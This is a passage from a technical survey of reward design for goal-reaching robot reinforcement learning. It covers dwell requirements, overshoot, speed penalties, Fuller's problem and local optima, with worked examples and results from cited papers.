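Under Rudin and colleagues' formula, a robot that stops half a metre from the target still gets 80% of the maximum task reward. Later designs split the position reward into a soft term, which helps a distant robot find the target, and a tight term, which rewards accuracy. He, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Agile But Safe*, used this approach to train a four-legged robot to run between obstacles. Each of their terms has the form

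1/(1 + (d/σ)²) × 1/Tᵣ during the last Tᵣ seconds.

The soft term uses a σ of 2 metres and a Tᵣ of 2 seconds, while the tight term uses 0.5 metres and 1 second. The table leaves out the factor 1/Tᵣ.

| Distance from target | Rudin and colleagues | Soft term | Tight term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 1 m | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 m | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 m | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

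He and colleagues wanted the robot to arrive early, so they added an "agile" term that applies throughout the episode. The term equals the forward speed divided by 4.5 m/s when the robot is heading roughly towards the goal, and 1 when it is within half a metre of the goal. The robot can't reach 4.5 m/s, so running about always earns less than standing at the goal. At its top speed of 3.1 m/s, the robot gets about 0.69. A separate stall penalty applies when the robot stands still more than two metres from the goal while facing away from it.

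In the last second, the reward also penalises the robot for deviating from a normal standing posture, but only within half a metre of the goal. A penalty that applies only inside a threshold gives the robot a reason to stop outside it. With He and colleagues' weights, a robot at 0.51 metres whose joint angles are off by a total of 1.5 radians avoids a penalty of 15 per step but forgoes 10 from the agile term and about 31 from the tight term, so going in is still better.

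Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Resilient Legged Local Navigation*, avoided this problem by making the standing term a reward. Their robot earned extra reward for being still and facing the right way near the target at the end of the episode, so crossing the threshold could only add to its return. Instead of penalising standing still, they applied a constant penalty to every step away from the target. This also discourages slow creeping and pacing, which Rudin and colleagues' stalling penalty would miss. A fall would end these penalties early, but they penalised falls separately.

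End-of-episode rewards suit a robot that may need to take a detour. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Robot Walker*, argue for a dense reward when the robot can't see obstacles in advance. Their robot had no camera and had to cross thin bars, poles and small pits that it noticed only on contact. Since it couldn't plan a way around them, they saw little benefit in leaving its route free, and rewarded it at every step with

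r_goal = 1/(0.4 + d).

Zhu and colleagues report that this made training much more stable. In simulation, 93.4% of their robots completed a 60-metre course of mixed traps. But their simulation experiments compare different inputs and training methods. They do not test the same robot with an end-of-episode reward, so the support for this choice is mostly the authors' reasoning.

Their reward also has a step at the threshold. The policy treats any distance under 20 cm as zero, and if the reward uses the same value, it jumps from about 1.67 to 2.5 there. This gives the robot a strong incentive to cross the threshold but none to go farther in. A separate term then rewards it for standing still.

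### Requiring the robot to stay

An end-of-episode window checks the robot at a time fixed in advance. Under a *dwell requirement*, the robot must instead stay within the tolerance for a set number of consecutive steps, whenever it arrives.

*Survival Reinforcement Learning* (Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues, 2026) starts with a method that minimises the time to first contact with the goal. With the largest networks, a simulated humanoid reached the target in 100% of episodes but spent almost none of the 1,000 steps there, because it lunged at the target and fell over. A simulated arm that had to push a cube to a target succeeded about 90% of the time, but it hit the cube so hard that the cube went past the target and spent almost no time there.

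The same objective worked well for a simulated four-legged "ant" in a maze, which spent more than 800 of the 1,000 steps at the goal. It also ran slightly past the target but then turned back. The episode continued after first contact, and the policy headed for the goal from wherever the ant was. Rewarding only the first contact therefore does the most harm when the robot can't easily recover from the way it arrived.

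Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues then redefined success as k consecutive steps in the goal region, and measured how often the robot was outside the region at a later step. With k = 1, this exit probability was close to 100% for both the arm and the humanoid. For the arm, it fell to about 30% at k = 4 and almost zero at k = 32. For the humanoid, which has to keep its balance to stay in place, it was still near 100% at k = 8. It fell to about 75% at k = 16 and 43% at k = 32, so meeting a dwell requirement does not guarantee that the robot will stay.

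They also prove a lower bound on the average time at the goal,

(1 − p) × (H − average time to meet the requirement),

where p is the highest exit probability at any step and H is the length of the episode. If the humanoid needs 200 steps to meet the requirement, an exit probability of 43% guarantees an average of at least 456 steps at the goal.

Liu and colleagues addressed this more directly by giving their arm a reward of 1 for every step within the tolerance. They let episodes end only at the time limit so that success would not cut off this reward. The arm reached the tolerance about as quickly with or without the reward. In the tasks where it did so, it failed to stay there throughout the final second 7.8% of the time without the reward and 2.4% with it.

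On a real arm, the dwell test also widened the learned policy's lead over damped least squares, a standard way of calculating joint movements. A target counted as reached if the arm stayed within the tolerance for half a second, and as held if it stayed there for the whole of the final five seconds. The learned policy reached 54 of 60 targets and held 43, while damped least squares reached 48 and held 17. Damped least squares uses no reward, so reward exploitation can't explain its failures to hold.

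Other recent work includes dwell time in the definition of the task. In *Whole-Body Dexterity* (2026), a robot completes a goal only if the object stays within 2 cm of its target, almost at rest and in contact with the required arms, for 10 consecutive control steps. Goals that involve holding the object require 25 steps. The same rule applies in training and testing, so a policy can't learn to satisfy an easier criterion than the one used to evaluate it.

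Strict tests can also fail a robot that has nearly finished. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) describes a policy that catches a tumbling object and stops its rotation. The policy failed in 5 of 1,000 trials. In all five, the object had at some point been turning at less than a seventh of the permitted rate. In three of them, the rate was within the limit at the end, but not throughout the final second as the test required.

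A success test can limit speed instead of requiring the agent to dwell at the target. In *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (2025), an episode with a two-jointed arm ends only when the fingertip is close to the target and the joints are turning slowly enough. The program can check this in a single time step, so it needs no counter. However, the arm may still be moving when it passes the test, and passing doesn't prove that it would have stayed near the target.

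Dwell requirements also make success rarer early in training. If an untrained policy has an 80% chance of staying in the goal region from one step to the next, only about 13% of its visits last 10 steps, and about 0.5% last 25. Liu and colleagues, who trained directly on a real arm, therefore started episodes close to the target so that the policy first learned to hold a pose, then increased the distance as training went on.

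## Overshoot: when the reward favours arriving too fast

The simulated humanoid that lunged at its target passed the success test and then fell over. A policy can arrive too fast for four reasons, which need different remedies. The reward may increase directly with speed. The episode may end on contact, so nothing that happens afterwards affects the reward. The policy's inputs may contain no information about its speed. Or the reward may favour stopping, but the policy has not yet learned to brake.

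### A mass that has to stop

Suppose a 1 kg mass rests on a frictionless track, 1 m from its target, and a policy can push it either way with up to 1 newton of force. The quickest way to stop at the target is to push at full force for half the distance and brake at full force for the other half, which takes 2.0 s. A mass that doesn't brake before the target gets there in 1.41 s, but it is then moving at 1.41 m/s and needs at least another metre to stop. It then has to return, so it comes to rest at the target after 4.83 s at the earliest.

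The table gives the undiscounted return for each policy under four rewards.

| Reward | Stop at the target | Pass through at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| −1 per second; contact ends the episode | −2.0 | −1.41 |
| Speed towards the target; contact ends the episode | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Speed in the original direction, for 5 s | 1.0 | 12.5 |
| Minus the distance to the target, for 5 s | −1.0 | −2.9 |

With the time penalty, passing through scores 0.59 higher. A contact bonus would not help, because both policies collect it and discounting makes it worth more to the one that arrives earlier.

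Before discounting, the bonus for speed towards the target gives both policies the same total, because speed added up over time is distance and both cover 1 m. Discounting slightly favours passing through, which earns 0.63 against 0.62 for stopping at γ = 0.99 and 50 steps per second. This bonus therefore does little harm on its own, as long as moving away from the target counts as negative. Otherwise, it becomes a progress bonus that the policy can collect repeatedly by moving away and approaching again.

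A bonus for speed in a fixed direction is much worse, because the mass can keep accelerating after it passes the target. The total reward over 5 s is 12.5.

The distance penalty is the only one of the four that clearly favours stopping. The figure of −2.9 is for a mass that starts braking as it crosses the target and then comes back, so it includes the penalty accumulated over the whole overshoot and return.

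### Rewards that pay for speed

In *A Walk in the Park* (2022), Smith, Kostrikov and Levine trained a four-legged robot to walk in about 20 minutes without a simulator. In early experiments, they rewarded its forward speed, measured along its own body. The robot dived forward, because falling onto its head moved it quickly in the direction its head pointed. They fixed this by projecting the velocity onto the ground plane. If the body points 60° downwards, moving along it at 1 m/s now counts as only 0.5 m/s, and a vertical drop counts as zero.

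Diving may not have been the best policy even with the faulty measurement. In the published set-up, a robot that stands still gets half the maximum reward on every step, and tilting by more than 30° ends the episode. A dive earns high reward for a few steps but loses all the later reward, so it looks more like a behaviour the robot found early in training than the optimal policy.

Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for forward speed and subtracted a penalty for power use. They wanted a moderate pace but could not get one. The robot stood still under the heaviest penalty, and under each of three lighter penalties it ran at about 1.25 m/s and reached the end of the course before time ran out.

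Capping the speed reward helped, but the robot usually still went faster than the cap. With a cap at 0.5 m/s, it averaged 0.63 m/s under two of the penalty weights and 0.76 m/s under the lightest, and it again stood still under the heaviest. Bohez and colleagues explain that a higher average speed makes the robot less likely to drop momentarily below the cap and lose reward.

### Episodes that end on contact

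Once an episode ends, the algorithm counts future reward as zero. *ReBound* (2026) describes how this affects Q-learning for a driving agent whose episodes end in collisions, and the same applies when episodes end in success. The algorithm therefore assigns the same value to the mass touching its target at 1.41 m/s as to the mass touching it at rest.

Deeper networks don't fix this. When Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues increased the depth of the humanoid's networks from 4 layers to 32, the share of episodes in which it touched the target rose from below 40% to 100%, but the time it spent there stayed negligible. If the humanoid had simply not learned to brake yet, the larger networks would probably have helped.

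They attribute the lunge to *bang-bang control*, which means always using full force in one direction or the other. But full force alone does not cause overshoot. The 2.0 s stop also uses full force throughout, and differs from the 1.41 s pass only in reversing the force halfway.

### Does the reward need to mention speed?

Designers often add a penalty on speed to make a robot stop. Zhang, Wang and Gao (2026), in *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control*, argue that this is usually unnecessary. They say a reward based on position alone is enough, provided the policy observes the robot's velocity.

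Their argument for the reward compares two runs that are identical except during certain steps. On those steps, one run stays near the target while the other is somewhere else, perhaps because it overshot. If the position reward is highest at the target, the first run earns at least some amount ε more on each of those steps. Its return is therefore higher by at least

ε × (the sum of γᵗ over those steps).

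Too much speed now means a worse position later, so the reward penalises excess speed indirectly. The learning algorithm can learn this because the critic predicts future reward from velocity as well as position. For a given position and velocity, the immediate reward is the same whether or not the policy brakes, so only the critic's predictions about later positions distinguish the two choices.

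The argument for observing velocity is a theorem that a smooth policy without memory cannot make a robot settle at its target using only its position. The theorem assumes that nothing outside the policy, such as friction, takes energy out of the motion.

The moving mass shows why, because a push that depends only on position acts like a spring. If the policy pushes towards the target with a force of 1 newton per metre of distance, the mass crosses the target at 1 m/s, stops 1 m beyond it, and swings back and forth forever. To stop the mass at the target, the policy would have to push differently on the way in and on the way out, but at a given position its input is the same in both directions.

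For robots with many joints, Zhang and colleagues consider a small cloud of starting states, described by position and momentum. Actions that depend only on position can change the cloud's shape but not its volume, so they cannot make every state in it settle at the target, which would require the volume to shrink to zero.

### Seven simulated tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested both claims with PPO. The reward was a position term minus β times the squared speed, and they varied β from zero upwards. Acrobot and Pendubot are two-link pendulums that must swing up and balance, with a motor only at the elbow or only at the shoulder, respectively. To succeed, a run had to meet limits on both position and speed at the same time. *Hold time* is the longest unbroken period within both limits, averaged over runs. A dash marks a result the paper shows only in a plot.

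| Task | Success, β = 0 | Hold time, β = 0 | Hold time, largest β | Hold time, β = 0, velocity hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 100% | 8.13 s | 0 s | – |
| Pendubot | 97.3% | 7.00 s | – | 0.0002 s |
| Pole on a cart | 100% | 7.81 s | – | 0.63 s |
| Double pendulum on a cart | 100% | 8.88 s | 0 s | 0.017 s |
| Quadcopter | 89.4% | 10.09 s | – | 0 s |
| Franka robot arm | 87.0% | 14.86 s | 1.46 s | 11.54 s |
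| Humanoid | 99.7% | 6.74 s | 0.09 s | 5.28 s |

On all seven tasks, the policies learned to approach the target, brake and stay there without any speed penalty. Besides distance, the humanoid's reward included a term for standing in the right posture near the target, but that term did not depend on velocity either.

Hiding the velocity had the effect the theorem predicts on the double pendulum, which still met the success test at some moment in 99.5% of runs but swung straight through. The arm and the humanoid lost only about a fifth of their hold time. Zhang and colleagues explain that the arm's joints have their own low-level controllers, which damp the motion, and that the humanoid loses energy through contact with the ground. Neither system therefore satisfies the theorem's assumption.

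Large speed penalties greatly shortened the time that policies held their position. A squared speed has no upper limit, so an occasional fast movement during exploration produces an enormous penalty. Because the critic learns from squared errors, it then fits those rare cases and fits everything else poorly. In one Pendubot run with β = 1, the most negative values the critic had to learn averaged about −3 million, and the pendulum held its position for 0.018 s. Capping the squared speed at 4 changed that average to about −1,150 and increased the hold time to 5.72 s. The same cap increased the arm's hold time from 0.008 s to 9.46 s. Both hold times were still shorter than with no speed penalty (6.87 s for the pendulum and 14.58 s for the arm).

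Zhang and colleagues found one case that needed a speed penalty, in which the arm had a target for its gripper's position and orientation but not for its seven joint angles. Such an arm can swing its elbow without moving the gripper, which leaves the position reward unchanged. The joints were slow enough only 8.8% of the time, compared with 75.9% when the reward specified every joint angle. A tiny speed penalty (β = 0.001) raised the figure to 77.5% and gave a hold time of 15.13 s. So a position reward is enough only if every unwanted movement changes a position that the reward measures.

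### Speed penalties in trajectory optimisation

Engineers partly inherited speed penalties from *trajectory optimisation*, in which a solver uses the equations of motion to calculate a whole sequence of positions, speeds and forces in advance. Zhang and colleagues also ran such a solver on the two pendulums, and there the penalty helped. The average hold time for Acrobot rose from 1.41 s without the penalty to between 3.2 and 3.4 s with moderate weights, and for Pendubot it rose from almost nothing to 3.8 s at a weight near 2. Very large weights reduced both to around zero.

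They attribute the benefit to the solver, which uses the curvature of the objective to choose its next step. An objective without speed terms has no curvature in the velocity directions. This may not be the full explanation, because the equations of motion tie each velocity to the position that follows, and the objective does include position. Changing a velocity therefore usually changes the objective too. These results are about planning with known equations, so they are not evidence that a learned policy needs the penalty.

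### Fuller's problem

A position-only objective does produce overshoot in one classic problem. *Fuller Phenomenon in multiple input control systems* (2014) describes the version Fuller proposed in 1963 as a point moving along a straight line with limited acceleration, which is the same system as the moving mass. The objective is to minimise the squared distance from the target, summed over time.

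Lokutsievskiy and Zelikin (2025), in *Finsler and sub-Finsler geodesics with chattering*, set out the solution. From any start other than rest at the target, there is exactly one best path. It uses full force throughout and comes to rest at the target in a finite time, but it reverses the force infinitely many times on the way. The intervals between reversals shrink by a constant factor μ ≈ 0.242, which is the root between 0 and 1 of

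μ⁴ − 3μ³ − 4μ² − 3μ + 1 = 0.

Each swing multiplies the distance from the target by μ², or about 0.059. A mass that starts at rest 1 m away therefore overshoots by 5.9 cm, then by 3.4 mm on the way back, then by 0.2 mm, and so on.

The timing follows from a curve given in *Chattering Phenomenon in Quantum Optimal Control* (2022), on which the force reverses when the mass's remaining distance equals a constant times its speed squared. The constant would have to be 0.5 for the mass to stop exactly at the target, but the value that fits μ is about 0.445, so the mass brakes slightly late. It pushes for 1.03 s instead of 1.00 s, crosses the target at 0.34 m/s, and comes to rest at the target after 2.72 s.

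Braking late reduces the total penalty because the mass is closer to the target throughout the braking phase, while the overshoot is small and brief. The reduction is only about 0.3%, from a total squared distance of 0.7667 for the direct stop to 0.7640. With plain distance instead of squared distance, a similar calculation gives an overshoot of 1.4 cm and a reduction of about 0.2%. Neither policy in the first table is quite the best one under the distance penalty.

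Fuller's mass does settle at the target, which is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' claim that a position reward makes a policy settle there. But their comparison of two runs assumes that the runs are identical except when one is near the target and the other is not. The direct stop and Fuller's path also differ on the way in, where Fuller's path is ahead, so the inequality doesn't rank them. Their worked example of a moving mass avoids the issue because it has no limit on force, so the mass can reach its target and stop in two steps.

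This kind of overshoot wouldn't show up in the hold time either, since hold time measures only the longest stay. The overshoot hardly matters for a pendulum, but if the target is the surface of a window, a policy that is optimal under squared distance hits the glass at 0.34 m/s.

The same may be true of more complicated robots. According to *Packings of Smoothed Polygons* (2024), researchers thought Fuller's problem was an oddity until Kupka showed that paths of this kind are candidate optima whenever a problem has enough dimensions. A real controller can't reverse infinitely often. At 50 steps per second, the fifth swing of the mass would already be shorter than a single step.

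### When training has not found braking

A robot may overshoot even when the reward favours stopping and the policy can observe its speed, because it has never tried braking for long enough to stop. At 50 steps per second, the mass needs 50 full-force braking steps in a row to stop from 1 m/s. Fifty full-force pushes in random directions typically change its speed by only about 0.14 m/s. Training therefore has to build up braking gradually, which works only if a little braking already improves the return.

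Under the distance penalty, a policy that brakes only after crossing the target can shorten its overshoot and raise its return by braking slightly earlier. Braking earlier keeps raising the return until the overshoot is down to about a centimetre. Under a time penalty that ends on contact, any braking lowers the return.

Designers can also help the agent explore braking. *Formula RL* (2021) used a separate exploration scheme for the brake when training a simulated racing car. With it, the agent learned to release the brake fully while accelerating and to release the accelerator fully while braking. It also learned to brake, release the pedal and wait before steering, as professional drivers do.

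The positive results on the seven tasks show that a position reward can teach braking with a great deal of practice, but not that it does so quickly. For six of the tasks, Zhang and colleagues used 2,300 updates of about 2.5 million steps each, or 5.7 billion steps per run. A single robot working at 50 steps per second would need more than three and a half years to take that many steps.

### What the remedies cost

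Suppose again that the mass pays 1 per second and that contact ends the episode. The table shows the best policy under several corrections.

| Correction | Arrival speed | Arrival time | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 m/s | 1.41 s | 1 m |
| Penalty of 4 × speed² per second | 0.5 m/s | 2.25 s | 12.5 cm |
| Penalty of 69 × speed² per second | 0.12 m/s | 8.4 s | 0.7 cm |
| Contact counts only at 0.12 m/s or less | 0.12 m/s | 1.89 s | 0.7 cm |
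| One-off charge at contact, 1 per m/s | 0 | 2.0 s | 0 |

A speed penalty works badly here because it applies equally along the whole route. The best policy keeps to a cruising speed that balances the two penalties and does not slow down near the end. A penalty large enough to reduce the arrival speed to 0.12 m/s also makes the whole trip take 8.4 s.

A speed limit in the success test gives the same arrival speed in less than a quarter of the time. *Whole-Body Dexterity* counts a success only if the object is moving at less than 0.12 m/s and turning at less than 1.5 rad/s. The mass would arrive right at the limit, which is edge-of-success behaviour but fairly harmless at this speed. Like a dwell requirement, a speed limit also makes success rarer early in training.

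A penalty on speed at the moment of contact eliminates the overshoot if it is proportional to speed and large enough. A penalty of 1 × speed² would leave an arrival speed of about 0.34 m/s, because squaring makes the penalty very small at low speeds.

*Target-speed bands* reward the agent for staying near a chosen speed. In *MIMIC-MJX* (2025), the reward peaks at the target speed, 0.5 m/s by default, and falls linearly to zero at a standstill and at twice the target. Smith and colleagues used a wider band, with full reward from the target speed to twice that. The wider band suits a robot that measures its speed poorly, as theirs did outdoors, but it also gives half the maximum reward for standing still.

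Both speed bands are for walking at a steady pace. With 1 newton of braking force, a mass that kept to 0.5 m/s until it reached the target would overshoot by 12.5 cm, so the band has to shift to lower speeds as the mass gets closer. The highest safe speed at a distance of d metres is √(2d) m/s, which is 1 m/s at 50 cm, 0.45 m/s at 10 cm and 0.14 m/s at 1 cm.

In *Robust Vision-based Goal-Reaching Control for Mobile Robots Using a Hierarchical Learning Framework*, Heydari Shahna, Mustalahti and Mattila (2026) gave a 6,000 kg off-road robot a reward that penalises turning too fast to stop near the target heading. A robot turning at a rate ω that can slow its turning at a rate a will turn through another ω²/(2a) before it stops. The reward penalises the square of any amount by which this angle exceeds the remaining heading error plus a small margin.

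For the moving mass, the equivalent stopping distance is v²/2. During the 2.0 s stop, this never exceeds the distance left, so the policy incurs no penalty, an advantage over penalising speed everywhere. But squaring the excess again makes the penalty weak. At a weight of about 4.6, stopping and passing through at full speed would be equally good, and the best policy would be a compromise that eases off the brake near the end and arrives at about 0.73 m/s.

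Heydari Shahna and colleagues added braking rules to the penalty. When the robot is within 30 cm of the goal and pointing almost straight at it, their software overrides the policy and stops the turning. The robot finished with a typical position error of 3 to 4 cm on asphalt and loose soil, but it never exceeded 0.25 m/s, and they report no comparison without the braking rules. Such rules also require the designer to know how hard the robot can brake.

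Rewarding low speed has a different drawback, because a robot that starts out slow can earn the reward by staying where it is. Faust, Maraqten and colleagues (2024), in *Velocity-History-Based Soft Actor-Critic*, trained a Pendubot for a competition and at first gave a bonus for low speed and low torque. Their formula would have given the pendulum 1.0 per step for hanging motionless and 1.8 for balancing upright. They added a factor that cut the reward for hanging motionless to about 0.12, but the policy still didn't learn the more efficient method of swinging backwards first to gather momentum.

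They then replaced the bonuses with penalties that are zero at the goal, and reported that learning became much more stable. The new reward still included a small penalty on squared speed. The competition scored energy use and speed as well as balance, so moving gently was part of the task.

When effort matters for its own sake, the designer can also avoid choosing a fixed weight for it. Bohez and colleagues trained a robot to minimise power use while keeping the speed reward above a set level, and the algorithm adjusted the balance between the two during training. For a target of 0.3 m/s, the robot averaged 0.34 m/s and used 90 watts, compared with 0.36 m/s and 155 watts for the best fixed weight.

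## Local optima: when the shaping signal leads to a dead end

A policy can also get stuck in a local optimum, even though completing the task would earn a higher return. The simplest cause is a wall between the agent and its goal.

### A pocket in a wall

On this map, an agent starts at S and has to reach the goal at G. It moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right, and # marks a wall.

```
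A . . . B . .
. # # # # . .
. . . . # . .
S . . P # . G
. . . . # . .
. # # # # . .
. . . . . . .
```

An agent that heads straight for the goal, G, enters the pocket at P, three squares from G. The way round takes 12 steps and passes A and B. The table compares four policies under two rewards. The first reward is minus the straight-line distance to G at every step, with γ = 0.99 and a limit of 100 steps. The second, used by Trott and colleagues, is given only at the end of the episode and is 1 for success or minus the distance otherwise.

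| Policy | Distance penalty at every step | Distance penalty only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Go to P and stay | −193 | −3 |
| Go to A and stay | −424 | −6.7 |
| Go to B and stay | −241 | −3.6 |
| Go round to G | −45 | 1 |

Reaching the goal is clearly best under both rewards. But a policy that has learned only the first seven of the route's 12 steps, as far as B, scores worse than one that stays in the pocket. The way out from P takes 15 steps, and for the first 11 the agent is farther from G than it was at P.

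Training also makes the agent less likely to step backward. If training has cut the probability of a backward step to 1% in each square of the pocket, the agent takes three in a row about once in a million tries, and it still has to find the other 12 steps.

*Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a teaching exercise, uses a grid with a goal and some pits, where falling into a pit ends the episode. The grid is small enough that the designer can calculate the best policy and compare it with the learned one. When the pit reward was +5, the agent ended in a pit in all ten runs. The best policy still went to the goal, for a return of 6.38 against about 4.0 for a pit, so the agent had failed to maximise its reward, even though it appeared to be exploiting a bad one. The pits were closer to the start, so the agent kept ending its episodes before it could find the goal.

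### Sibling Rivalry

Trott and colleagues' remedy, *Sibling Rivalry*, uses pairs of attempts to find out where the policy is getting stuck. It works as follows:

1. Run the current policy twice from the same start towards the same goal.
2. Give each attempt a reward of 1 if it reached the goal. Otherwise, give it min(0, −d + d̄), where d is the distance from its final position to the goal and d̄ is the distance to the other attempt's final position.
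3. Always learn from the attempt that ended farther from the goal. Learn from the closer one only if it reached the goal or if the two ended within a distance ε of each other.

Suppose one attempt on the map ends in the pocket at P. Its sibling would then score −3 for also ending at P, −2.5 for ending at A and −0.4 for ending at B, so the route round the wall now scores better than the pocket.

The third step matters because the attempt at P also gets a reward for being far from its sibling. If the sibling ended at A, the attempt at P would score 0, and learning from it would reinforce ending in the pocket. The algorithm discards that attempt when ε is below 4.2 squares.

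A fixed penalty for ending near P would not be enough. The square just above P is also in the pocket, and an attempt that ends there scores −2.2 when its sibling ends at P. That is better than ending at A, so the policy might move there first. But then both attempts would tend to end there, and the score would fall to −3.2. Once both attempts reach the goal, each receives 1, as under the original sparse reward.

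Trott and colleagues tested the method on four tasks, with five training runs per method on the first three. They compared it with *hindsight experience replay*, which treats a failed attempt as a success at reaching wherever it ended, and with a *curiosity bonus* for situations the agent predicts badly.

| Task | PPO with distance reward | With Sibling Rivalry | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
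| Point moving through a maze | Never reached the goal | Found the goal in all runs | Hindsight replay succeeded in 1 of 5 runs; curiosity rarely found the goal |
| Four-legged "ant" in a U-shaped maze | Never reached the goal | Found the goal in all runs | Hindsight replay found the goal in 3 of 5 runs, curiosity in 2 |
| Copying a pattern on a 13 × 13 pixel grid | No progress | Learned the task | Hindsight replay learned quickly; curiosity failed |
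| Copying a structure in Minecraft | Stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes | Built accurately | Not compared |

In the pixel task, if 20 of the 169 pixels should be on, switching on a random pixel is a mistake 88% of the time. The agent therefore learns to stop switching pixels before it learns which ones to switch. This happens even though the task has no walls and never requires the agent to move away from the target pattern.

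The method works without a map but requires a suitable ε. In the point maze, low values made the agent explore too much and progress slowly, while high values left it stuck in the same dead-end corridor as ordinary PPO. On the longest U-shaped corridor, success depended on choosing ε carefully. The algorithm also has to finish whole episodes before each update.

In *The Courage to Stop* (2025), the agent learns to end unpromising episodes early. In mazes with a straight-line distance reward, this helped it avoid several dead ends and reach the target within a limited training budget.

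### The flipped Lego brick

The brick-flipping robot that Krakovna and colleagues describe comes from work by Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*. A simulated arm had 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds, to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The full reward had five parts:

| Stage | Condition | Reward |
|---|---|---|
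| Reach | Fingers in a box around the first brick | 0.125 |
| Grasp | First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stack | Bricks stacked | 1 |
| Approach the first brick | Rises as the fingers get closer | 0 to 0.125 |
| Carry to the second brick | Rises as the held brick gets closer | 0.25 to 0.5 |

With the stacking reward alone, the arm learned nothing. With the grasp reward added, it slowly learned to grasp, and adding the reach reward sped this up. In both cases learning stopped at grasping. The arm learned to stack only with the full reward, which included the two gradually rising terms.

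Popov and colleagues report that a robot arm would not stack bricks because the grasp reward stopped before the stacking reward began. Suppose 100 steps remain, and each step earns 0.25 while the arm holds the brick or 1 once the brick is stacked. Holding the brick throughout earns 25. Stacking it earns 90 if placing it takes 10 steps without reward. If a failed attempt earns nothing, the arm should try only if its chance of success is above about 28%, which is unlikely for an arm that has never stacked.

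The carrying term rewards the arm for moving the brick into position. It also raises the reward for holding the brick there to as much as 50, so the required chance of success rises to 56%. But the arm is presumably much more likely to succeed from directly above the second brick.

Popov and colleagues mention the flip in a single clause, explaining that the code calculated the grasp reward from the wrong reference point on the brick. Krakovna and colleagues identify this point as the bottom face. The published grasp reward is a fixed 0.25 above a height of 3 cm, though Krakovna and colleagues' description could suggest that it increased with height. Turning the brick over apparently raised its bottom face enough to pass this threshold.

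Under the published reward, policies that stacked reliably earned more than 100. Flipping the brick would have earned 75 even with the maximum carrying reward on every step, so it was a local optimum where learning stopped.

However, Popov and colleagues found the problem while they were still designing the reward, and they don't give the exact version they were using. If that version rewarded only grasping, flipping would have earned as much per step as lifting, and it could have been the best policy because it was easier. Either way, the grasp term had a loophole, because flipping the brick raised its bottom face high enough to pass a test meant to detect lifting.

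Correcting the reference point would close this loophole but would not teach the arm to stack. Popov and colleagues also tried starting episodes partway through the task. When they started episodes at random points along a trained controller's successful attempts, the arm learned from the stacking reward alone within 1 million steps, compared with up to 10 million from the usual starting positions with the full shaped reward. This method removes the need for a shaping reward, but it requires a person or program that can already do the task, at least in part. When they started some episodes with the brick already in the gripper, the arm still could not learn from the stacking reward alone.

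### Using a map or an expert's plan

On the map above, replacing straight-line distance with the number of steps along the shortest open path removes the local optimum. The start is then 12 steps from the goal, A is 9, B is 5 and P is 15. Entering the pocket now makes the score worse, and every step of the correct route improves it.

Much of the work since Trott and colleagues' paper has used shortest-path distances. Khabibullaev and Dandekar review several examples, and their own grid experiments favoured shortest-path potentials. In 2024, Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt found that shortest-path rewards worked better than simple distance in mazes. In a 2026 drone study, the success rate at 9 m/s was 43.75% with a shortest-path distance and 0% with straight-line distance. Most of these studies used rewards that were not potential-based, so their results may depend partly on how the reward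 used the distance.

In *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* (2026), a small two-legged robot trained with a straight-line reward walked towards the goal and pressed against the nearest wall of a maze. The paper instead placed ten waypoints along the known solution and rewarded progress through them in order. This makes the direction of progress clear, but someone has to solve each maze first, which requires more knowledge than the obstacle map needed for a shortest-path reward.

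An expert can instead supply a simplified model and let a program find the route. In *Learning with Expert Abstractions for Efficient Multi-Task Continuous Control* (Jewett and Saisubramanian, 2025), the expert divides the environment into simple states, such as grid squares, and specifies which actions lead from one to another. The expert also supplies a rule for matching the robot's exact position to one of these states. A planner then finds the optimal path, which provides both the potential and the next subgoal for the policy.

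In a U-shaped maze, the grid model worked well, and adding subgoals to the potential made little difference. The subgoals became important on courses where the walls or lava moved between episodes. After training on mazes that included courses with one wall, the full method succeeded more than 90% of the time on courses with two or three walls.

The expert's model also has to be detailed enough. Jewett and Saisubramanian tried one that treated each room as a single state. This worked for a task with a locked door between two rooms, but the U-shaped maze was all one room, so the model gave no information about the way round the wall. A grid model can also hide which side of a locked door the agent is on if the door occupies a whole square, and the planner may then choose an impossible subgoal. They fixed this by assigning the space on each side of the door to the neighbouring square.

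### Exploring for longer

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Achievement Guided Exploitation*, require the policy to keep exploring until it performs well. For actions on a continuous scale, their method (GAGE) sets a minimum standard deviation for the random variation in each action:

σ ≥ σ₀(1 − g),

where g is the average goal reward divided by the maximum possible. With σ₀ = 0.5 and actions between −1 and 1, the minimum is 0.5 when the policy earns no goal reward and 0.25 when it earns half the maximum.

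GAGE was tested with PPO on five simulated tasks with many local optima, including a humanoid turning cartwheels and a robot dog climbing a sloping balance beam. The dog received equally weighted rewards for moving forward, staying on the beam and keeping the right orientation. If each term has the same maximum, standing still can earn two thirds of the total reward without the risk of walking. With ordinary PPO, the dog learned to balance and then stopped exploring.

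With σ₀ = 0.5, GAGE solved all five tasks, while PPO failed on them with its default settings. Tuning PPO's usual exploration bonus improved four tasks but not the balance beam. A bonus for unfamiliar situations did not solve the tasks. Yan and colleagues suggest that for these robots, most unfamiliar situations are falls.

The tightrope task shows why a high return can be misleading. In a version where the policy chose from a fixed set of actions, three of five PPO runs at one setting learned to stand still and save energy. At another setting, all five moved, but they were so unsteady and wasted so much energy that their returns were lower.

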